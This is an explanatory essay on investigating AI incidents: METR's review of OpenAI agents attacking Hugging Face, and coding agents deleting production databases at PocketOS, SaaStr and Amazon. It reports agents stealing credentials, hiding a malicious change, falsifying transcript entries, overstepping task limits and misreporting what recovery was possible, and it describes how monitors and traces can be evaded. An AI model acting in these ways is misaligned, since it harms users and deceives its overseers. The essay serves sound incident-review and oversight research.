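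To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because clock readings tend to come in groups, so most of the hidden times had close neighbours. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The clock readings among them were accurate to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

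The estimates also agree with the table of events in OpenAI's technical report:

| Event | METR's approximate time (UTC) | OpenAI's time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent shares working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| An agent first reads files from a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent first runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

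METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI commented on METR's drafts, so the agreement between their accounts is not a fully independent check. The method can put the main events in order, but it would be a poor way to decide which of two agents acted first within the same minute.

### Gaps and false entries

The containers in which the agents ran their commands sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset also returned the agent's memory to that point and erased the most recent part of its transcript, but the messages it had posted remained on the board. One agent later found messages it had posted and wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them.

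METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. An unknown number of transcripts also end too early. The board revealed both kinds of gap because it was a separate record of what the agents had written. An investigator with only the transcripts could have missed them.

False entries were harder to find. Some agents interfered with the software that ran their tool calls, so a transcript could show a command or result that differed from the real one. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found clear evidence of such entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification. The later search also missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher.

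All the false entries the team found were small tests, and the steps that prepared them were still visible in the transcripts. The team found no case of an agent successfully changing an older entry. It could not rule out more skilful falsification, though it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts. A hash chain would not have exposed entries that were false when first written, but a separate log of the commands the machine actually ran could have, as long as the agents could not reach that log as well.

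OpenAI's account of the manipulation is hard to reconcile with METR's. In its technical report, OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Perhaps the graders and monitors read a different log, but neither organisation says so. This matters because an investigator has to know which copy of a transcript to trust.

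### Using AI to read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 72,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate they used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free. Like Hugging Face, they ran into safety filters until OpenAI gave them access to the model without the filters.

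The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the case did not make the deception clear. A second analyst suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

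The analysis also involved a conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol, the model analysing the attack, had powered about 5% of the agents that took part in it. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but acknowledges that it might have missed such lies.

Some findings are much less exposed to these problems than others. Anyone with the data can check whether a message appears in a transcript, but a count of agents with a particular motive depends on the analyst's judgement, which the team often lacked the time to check by hand.

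### Whether the inquiry was independent

The inquiry's independence is open to serious challenge, mostly because of what METR itself disclosed. OpenAI set the dates and supplied all the data. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agreed questions covered what the agents had done, how they reasoned and how they worked together, but excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs and how training had produced the behaviour. Events before 26 June and after 13 July were also out of scope.

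OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than a hundred verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about the main model's training and about the container resets, and it commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

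The investigators reply that they took no payment beyond the credits and stand by their conclusions. They also say OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions, except where noted. They credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing unredacted transcripts.

The reply is fairly convincing on the questions the team was allowed to study. It showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was inadequate, and it reported falsified records that OpenAI's report plays down. But it doesn't help with the questions that were out of scope. One of the most important is whether OpenAI should have stopped the test on 27 June, and the only public evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

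The team also had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant the team could not rerun the agents to test what had caused their behavior. For example, they could not give an agent the same context with a solvable task and see whether it still joined the attack.

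### How the explanation changed

In July, the usual explanation was that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gave this explanation, which was consistent with the datasets that Hugging Face knew the agents had opened.

The transcripts show that within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flag alone would have been enough to pass. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

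METR's AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. They judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels closely, and the two motives are hard to separate because another agent's transcript could reveal both a solution and something about the grader. The early explanation was therefore partly right but incomplete. OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while its shorter summary also mentions the grader.

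The August reports corrected other parts of the early account. The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but the transcripts show hundreds of agents dividing up the work. The warning signs also turned out to date back to May.

OpenAI partly blames impossible tasks, and its records can be used to test that explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). If difficulty had made no difference, about 22% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board would have come from this group, but 93% did. This is strong evidence of a connection, though agents with hard tasks may have run for longer and had more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part.

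### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced the following changes to its monitoring and response:

- It now requires monitoring of reasoning traces in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For its Astra models, the rule covers all other use with tools as well.
- The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.
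- Staff who receive such a page are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- OpenAI is recording account, network and administrative activity more consistently across its research systems, and adding sensors to the machines that run the agents.
- It is building a tool to find and stop tests by type of task or agent.
- New rules will define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

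The 30-minute rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders correctly identified the source of that alert and still let the test continue. The new escalation rules address that mistake more directly by listing unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. No such monitors were running on these tests in July. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after improving its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

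Most of these changes should help OpenAI notice an incident sooner, but they do less to help investigators reconstruct it. In its two August publications, OpenAI did not announce exact times for each action in a transcript or a way to keep the activity that a container reset erases.

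## Explanations that the record has not tested

The first explanation of the Hugging Face attack stood for about a month, until investigators read the agents' transcripts and found it incomplete. Most explanations of AI incidents never get that kind of check. Five of them tend to end an inquiry early because they sound like findings:

| Explanation | What it claims | What it leaves out | Record that could refute it |
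|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent went rogue" | The agent did something nobody had asked for or allowed | How it had the power to do it, and what it had read beforehand | The full context, if it contains an instruction that called for the action |
| "User error" | A person made the mistake and the system worked properly | What the agent chose to do, and why one mistake did so much damage | Tool calls and approvals, if the agent took the harmful step without a person's request |
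| "Hallucination" | The model invented something false | Where the false statement came from | The saved context, if the false statement was already in it |
| "An unauthorised change" | Someone altered the system without permission | Who did it, and how it got past the controls | The change history, if it shows an approval, or if the behaviour began before the change |
| The agent's own confession | The agent has reported why it acted | The agent wrote the report afterwards | The earlier context and tool calls, if they contradict it |

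Any of the five can be correct, but people usually settle on one before anyone has looked at the record in the last column.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The company's founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. For this it needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in an unrelated file.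 PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway one `volumeDelete` command, and nine seconds later the production database was gone.

Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. On Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could get the data back.

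Crane had also asked the agent why it did this. The agent began its reply by quoting an instruction never to guess, and admitted that it had guessed. It wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against destructive commands and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane called the reply "the agent on the record, in writing".

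Railway recovered the data that weekend. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. But Crane's first post already quotes a public reply from Cooper, so the 30 minutes probably started with a later, direct conversation. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, described the recovery as apparently complete and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

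Railway gave its own account four days after the deletion, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab explains that a deletion in Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours and could be undone, while the same command through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster.

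### What the PocketOS record established

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had caused the deletion. Others blamed permissions and backups. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists four failures: a token with too much power, no confirmation step, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval for irreversible actions. It also wrongly calls the command unauthenticated; the published command includes a token. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes a security executive who calls the deletion an access control failure, although he takes the agent's confession at face value.

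Neither company published its logs. Some points are still reliable, either because Crane and Railway agree on them despite their opposed interests or because Railway admitted them to its own disadvantage.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's command deleted the production volume | Crane and Railway published the same command | Established |
| The token could delete anything in the account | Both accounts | Established |
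| The API lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay | Railway's admission | Established |
| The last three months of data were lost | What Crane could see at the time | Refuted by the recovery |
| Nobody asked the agent to delete anything | Crane's account and the confession | Plausible, but needs the session's transcript |
| The agent assumed that only staging would be affected | The confession alone | Untested |

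Railway repeats the claim that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but this adds little support because the company presumably relied on Crane's account. Its servers received only the command, not the conversation that led to it.

Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. An archived copy of those steps would show what PocketOS saw. Crane's warning about backups was accurate for ordinary ones. *Backups*, in Railway's documentation, still states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

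Critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. Both may be right, because an agent with permission to read a whole disk can use any passwords it finds there. The session's settings would show whether PocketOS had given the agent that permission.

Blaming permissions is better supported than blaming a rogue agent, because people can check the permissions explanation without knowing why the agent acted. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume, and a 48-hour delay would have made the deletion reversible. But permissions don't explain why the agent chose to delete a volume in response to a mismatched credential. The agent's choice and its permissions both contributed, but only the role of permissions has much public evidence behind it.

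The confession can be checked in part. The tool calls would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation, and Crane's messages would show whether he had asked for a deletion. If an earlier reply from Railway had labelled the volume "production", that would cast doubt on the agent's claim that it assumed staging. The rule quoted in the confession forbids destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks changes to code), but the agent sent its command to a hosting company. The deletion plainly went against the spirit of that rule, but confirming that the agent broke every safety rule, as Crane says it admitted, would require the saved instructions.

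### When the agent is wrong about the damage

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, another agent's account of a deletion nearly made the damage worse. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform. He had told it to change nothing, but Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then admitted to "panicking" and to a "catastrophic failure". It also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data anyway.

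SaaStr's account calls the agent's false statement about rollback deception, but it also lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation as a cause. Replit's chief executive gave the same reason, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. An agent without the page on rollback may simply have been wrong. If the page was in its context, missing documentation can't explain the false statement. The public can't tell which happened because Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out. The Stack also found that Replit's introductory guide described the rollback feature, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim in a few minutes.

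The agent wrote that it "panicked" in response to empty query results. Panic is a state of mind and hard to test, but a log of the agent's queries would show whether any came back empty before the deletion. The record would also show that SaaStr's test and live versions used the same database, which SaaStr had not realised and the agent's confession left out.

### Why a confession is new text

A model keeps no separate memory of why it made a tool call. When someone asks later, the scaffold sends it the conversation so far, followed by the question, and the model generates a reply from that text. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes such an explanation as a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. The explanation may draw on the same internal information that led to the tool call, but nothing guarantees this, and the model could instead produce a plausible account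 from the transcript.

By the time someone asks an agent to explain what it did, the context has usually changed. It now includes the damage and a question from an upset user, and the scaffold may have removed the original reasoning to save space. If the lamp shop asks its agent "Why did you ignore the price?", the agent may accept that it ignored the price, even if it was following the line about refunding damaged orders in full.

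*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets conditions for treating a model's report about itself as real introspection. The report must be accurate, and the model must not have worked it out merely by reading its own output. The PocketOS confession has not met the second condition, since almost everything in it could have come from the transcript. An investigator can test this by giving the same transcript to a model that had no part in the incident and asking it to explain the deletion. If that model produces much the same confession, the original adds no information beyond the transcript.

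Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave two opposite explanations of its "white genocide" replies of Wednesday 14 May 2025. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports the first, that xAI had instructed Grok to discuss the subject. CNBC found that by Thursday morning Grok was denying that anyone had programmed it to do so. That evening xAI confirmed that someone had changed Grok's prompt.

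The first explanation was therefore close to the truth, but this doesn't mean Grok had introspected. CNBC notes that in its earlier replies, Grok cited posts and news reports about its own behaviour and inferred from them that it had been deliberately adjusted. If xAI had already removed the instruction by Thursday, the denial may have been accurate about that day's prompt and still wrong about Wednesday's.

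A model can also describe its mistake well without judging any better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked six leading models to guess which of several answers a teenager had written, then told them the truth and asked for an explanation. One model used "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages the researchers read, it used the word to describe its own reasoning. That model named the bias most fluently and was also the most affected by it. Each session ended after the explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the diagnosis would have improved the next guess.

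*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares model explanations with a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people gave plausible but false reasons for their choices. Investigators still interview human witnesses, and they can reasonably question an agent too, provided they treat its answer as a lead.

Training may make such answers more useful. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to predict how they would behave if their input were different. The models' predictions kept tracking their behaviour as it drifted, even though the training examples stayed the same. This is good evidence that some models can learn to report on themselves. It doesn't show that an ordinary agent's account of one past action is accurate, but it suggests that investigators would do better to ask "Would you have refunded $480 without the new line?", because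 they can test that prediction by replay.

### What reasoning traces reveal

A reasoning trace is better evidence than a confession because the model wrote it before acting. It can still omit what influenced the action.

Researchers often test whether a trace mentions what affected the answer by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint at a particular answer in the prompt. If the answer changes to match the hint, they check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose 40 answers change and 12 of their traces mention the hint. The other 28 traces omit something that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind, along with an earlier study from 2023, as showing that models often use a hint without mentioning it.

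*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine open models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with the point where the answer appeared in the reasoning trace. The two often differed, and most commonly the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled. The last argument before a tool call in an incident may therefore have played no part in the decision to make that call. The method measures only the timing of an answer, and the result may not carry over to the largest models because those tested had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

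*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) studied the reverse problem, whether models acknowledge the influence of reasoning that is in the trace. It found that this reasoning affects their outputs but that they don't acknowledge it, so an agent's denial that a passage mattered is weak evidence. The paper also cites work showing that models trained under a monitor that reads their reasoning can learn to write harmless-looking traces while doing harm.

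Traces may still be useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites two studies from 2025 that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written reasoning to do the task. A model can take a hint without writing anything down, but an agent that spends days breaking into a server probably needs its written reasoning. This supports METR and Redwood's use of traces in the Hugging Face case. The agents' reasoning showed an interest in the grader that nobody had inferred from the datasets the agents opened, although the investigators could not confirm the motive by replay.

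*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that anyone who uses traces as evidence first test whether they reflect what the model relied on. One way is to change a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes. If the trace for the lamp refund mentions the line "Refund damaged orders in full", the shop has good reason to rerun the step without that line. Its absence from the trace would be only weak evidence that the line had no effect, because models so often leave out what influenced them.

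### An unauthorised change

xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on an "unauthorized modification" to its prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May. The company added that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that xAI did not name the person. In February 2025, after a prompt change briefly stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as a major spreader of misinformation, the company had blamed an employee who used to work at OpenAI.

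Somebody very likely changed the prompt, since the behaviour began and ended abruptly and xAI had little to gain by inventing the change. The claim that the change was unauthorised rests on the company's word. The change history would test that claim by showing which account made the edit, who could approve it, and whether anyone did. If several people could skip review, the word "unauthorised" would also overstate how strict the controls were.

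xAI's statement gives the time of the change, which allows another test. If Grok brought up the subject unprompted before then, the change could not be the whole cause. Outsiders would need the original replies to check this, but Platformer reports that many have been deleted.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers at all hours. Published prompts let the public see what changed. They don't show who approved it.

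### User error at Amazon

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes. Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

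Both accounts could be true. A badly configured role could have given Kiro permission to delete the environment, and Kiro could have chosen to use it. Amazon addressed only the permission in its statement. To show that Kiro's part didn't matter, Amazon would have to show that an engineer asked for the deletion, or that an engineer with the same role would probably have done the same thing. Amazon did not publish the access log or Kiro's session, which would help show either.

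The word "user" also obscures a policy decision. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had the same permissions as human operators. Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the incident, so an engineer who let Kiro work without a second reviewer may not have broken any rule.

Amazon also called the Financial Times' report of a second event affecting its cloud business "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened, but in another part of Amazon. The denial was correct about the cloud business, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean there was no second event.

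In a separate statement about failures of its shopping site, Amazon wrote that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon attributed the incident to user error and called the cause "unrelated to AI". Someone else might have called the advice a hallucination. Comparing the advice with the version of the wiki page that the tool read would test that explanation. If the page contained the wrong instruction, the tool repeated an old document, much as the blender shop's agent applied last year's refund policy, and the fix is to update the wiki. If the page was vague and the tool filled in the rest, the model contributed to the error too. Either way, an AI tool gave the advice, so "unrelated to AI" is hard to defend.

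### When human error is the right finding

Some incidents do come down to a person's mistake. Suppose the lamp shop requires a manager to approve large refunds, and a manager approved the $480. Human error would be a fair finding if the record showed the following:

- The approval came from the manager's own account, before the payment.
- The screen showed that one lamp of ten had broken and that the refund was for all ten.
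- The agent paid the amount the manager approved.
- Managers usually caught mistakes like this when they saw the same screen.

If the screen showed only a customer's name and an "Approve" button, the manager had no fair chance to notice the problem. The last item matters because hindsight makes a warning look more obvious than it was. If most managers approve such refunds, the screen or the workload is a better place to look for the cause.

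By this standard, the evidence against PocketOS is mixed. Somebody there made a mistake by creating a powerful token and leaving it in a file. But Railway concedes that its own process for creating tokens made it easiest to get one with too much access. In a separate incident at Meta, an engineer followed an agent's bad advice. ITPro attributes this to human error, but doesn't describe what the engineer saw or could have checked.

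Human error is the better-supported explanation for OpenAI's decision on 27 June 2026 to let its ExploitGym test continue, because its responders had already traced the alert to the right agents. The record doesn't yet show what the on-call staff knew about the message board when they advised that the test could go on, or whether they believed they had the authority to stop it.

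## How a post-incident review is conducted

A post-incident review, which software teams also call a postmortem, is a structured inquiry that sets out what happened, why, and what will change. Finding out what OpenAI's on-call staff knew on 27 June requires such a review. The methods come largely from website operations, aviation and psychology, and most of them apply to AI systems with little adjustment.

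### Records first, then interviews

Someone from outside the team that built or ran the system should lead the review. In the lamp case, the manager who wrote the new prompt line can explain it best, but would probably prefer the review to find that the model misread the order. OpenAI has argued that outside assessors protect a company against self-confirmation.

The reviewer builds a timeline from records before interviewing anyone, because hindsight distorts memories. Technical logs are only part of the material. Sidhu and colleagues would also have organisations keep design changes made after launch, lists of the risks they assumed, and the routes for approving or escalating a decision. For the lamp refund, the timeline might look like this (the details are invented):

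| Time | Event | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 15:20 | The support manager adds "Refund damaged orders in full" to the system prompt | Prompt change history | Known |
| Monday 15:40 | The new prompt passes all 60 release tests | Test log | Known |
| Tuesday 10:02 | The agent reads that one lamp of ten arrived broken | Saved context | Known |
| Tuesday 10:02 | The agent follows the new line | Replay with and without the line | Inferred |
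| Tuesday 10:03 | The payment service pays $480 | Payment service's log | Known |
| Tuesday morning | A clerk sees the refund and assumes that a manager approved it | Clerk's memory | Reported |

Reviewers then use interviews to learn what the records can't show, such as what the manager meant by "damaged orders" and what the clerk's screen displayed. Asking "What did you expect to happen?" usually gets a more useful answer than asking "Why didn't you check?"

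Next, the reviewer lists the possible causes and the evidence that would rule out each one, as with the six explanations for the lamp refund. If a model has done something alarming, one possible cause is misalignment, meaning that the model knowingly acted against its developer's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone cannot establish misalignment, and that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. The reviewer tests each possible cause against the records and, where possible, by replay.

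### Hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those he told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

Professionals also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991, Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. Some read that the injury was temporary, and others read an otherwise identical case in which it was permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

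A reviewer can reduce the bias by asking people who don't know the outcome. The lamp shop could show ten managers its new prompt line, mixed in with several harmless edits, and ask what might go wrong with each. If only one manager thinks of a partly damaged order, the original manager's oversight was ordinary, and the shop should not rely on managers to catch the next such problem.

### Blame and its limits

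In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw described how his company at the time, the online marketplace Etsy, let engineers who had contributed to an outage explain in detail what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued that people who expect punishment leave out the details that others need to prevent a repeat. Google's reliability engineers adopted a similar rule. According to their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), reviewers should assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

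That assumption is a good way to start an interview, but it makes a bad finding because a reviewer who has accepted it in advance will not treat anything in the record as evidence against it. It can also protect people who should be held accountable for a decision, and an executive who overruled a warning has more to gain from it than an engineer who mistyped a command.

Defenders of blameless reviews reply that giving a full account is a form of accountability, and that a company can deal with recklessness in a separate process. This is convincing for engineers, whose managers can start that process, but less so for a company's own leaders, because there may be nobody to start one. A sensible compromise is for the review to leave out names but state which role made each decision, what that person had been told, and whether they had the authority to decide otherwise.

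*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control and moves the inquiry away from individuals altogether. Every controller, human or software, acts on a picture of the process it controls, and accidents can follow when that picture is wrong and no feedback corrects it. The reviewer maps who controls what, then asks what feedback each controller received and why its action made sense at the time. For example, if the lamp shop's manager saw only customer satisfaction scores, a tenfold refund would have looked like a success.

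### One root cause or several factors

Many organisations look for a single root cause, often by asking "why?" about five times. The agent refunded $480 because its prompt included an instruction to refund damaged orders in full, and that instruction was added because customers had complained about slow partial refunds. But a reviewer who starts by asking why the payment went through will instead find the missing approval limit. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that naming a root cause is fundamentally wrong, because serious failures require several faults, none of them sufficient alone.

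Supporters of looking for a single root cause have a point about priorities. When a review lists fifteen contributing factors, readers can overlook the one that matters, and a team can fix the three easiest and consider the work finished. A long list is also harder to refute than a single cause.

Cook's side has the better account of how failures happen, but reviewers should still test each factor on the list. A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe, so the reviewer should be able to say what evidence would show that it made no difference. The lamp shop can test one factor by replaying the refund without the new line, and another by checking whether a $100 approval limit would have stopped the payment. "Poor communication" belongs on the list only if somebody can name a message that would have changed the outcome.

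### Turning findings into changes

Every change needs an owner, a date and a later check. For the lamp shop:

| Contributing factor | Change | Owner and date | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt line didn't cover partly damaged orders | Rewrite the line to cover damaged items only | Support manager, 3 March | Replay the saved case 60 times |
| No release test included such an order | Add this case and five variants | Test engineer, 10 March | Put the old line back and confirm that the tests fail |
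| The payment service accepted any amount | Require approval above $100 | Payments engineer, 17 March | Attempt a $480 refund on a test account |

For an AI system, reviewers can turn the failed run into a permanent test and repeat it enough times to put a useful upper limit on the failure rate. Sixty runs without a failure put that limit at about 5%, with 95% confidence. Reviewers can also test variants of the case, because a prompt edited to mention broken lamps might fix the original case and still fail on chipped plates.

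The same fault may also exist elsewhere. The shop can search for other full refunds issued since Monday afternoon on orders with several items, and check whether its other agents have the same line. It should run the saved case on any model it plans to move to, since a new model may respond to the line differently.

Reviewers also have to decide where the fix belongs. A deployer usually can't retrain the model, and rewording a prompt only makes the error less likely. A check in the scaffold could compare the refund with the price of the items the customer named. The approval limit works whatever the model does, though it lets through wrong refunds below $100 and gives managers more to read. If the fault appears with many deployers' prompts, the provider should correct the model. When money is involved, the deployer should put the approval limit in place first, then fix the prompt to reduce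 how often the limit is needed.

### OpenAI's reviews of the sycophancy update

OpenAI completed the release of an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

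OpenAI published two reviews within days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave one main explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called the first review "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of an outage.

That second review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how such an update comes about. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the problem worse in some cases, though it had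 no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, those users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable results, and it now says that launching was the wrong decision.

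The A/B test could not have shown whether the update made the model more helpful or more flattering, because users would probably give high ratings in either case. One of the test's measures was thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to increase.

| Step | What OpenAI published | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer from outside the team | An unsigned company post | No sign of one |
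| Timeline | Dates for the release and reversal, none for the testing or the decision | Partial |
| Known and inferred | Phrases such as "early assessment" and "may have played a part" | Good |
| Rival causes and tests | Several possible causes, no experiment to separate them | Weak |
| Contributing factors | Training changes, a missing evaluation and the launch decision | Good |
| Changes with owners and dates | Six areas of change, without owners or deadlines | Partial |
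| Later check | None described | Missing |

OpenAI may have done more internally. The most important gap is the lack of an experiment to test its explanation, which blames a combination of changes, including better use of user feedback, memory, and fresher data. Training a version with each possible combination of these three would take eight versions (2 × 2 × 2) and would show whether all three were needed. This would be expensive, but without it the company's explanation is a hypothesis.

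The review may also contain some hindsight. OpenAI writes that it should have paid closer attention to its testers, which seems right in retrospect. But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and the review doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they usually felt uneasy about such updates, their unease in April was weak evidence of a problem.

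OpenAI's promised changes cover the decision to launch as well as the model itself. The company said it would treat issues such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, would sometimes let volunteers test a model before launch, and would announce even subtle updates.

### Who should conduct the review

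A company investigating its own incident knows the system best and can start the same day, but it also chooses which questions to ask and what to publish. On 28 July 2026, a week after it became known that the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's, METR proposed that AI companies log cases in which agents act against human intentions and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 such cases across four companies.

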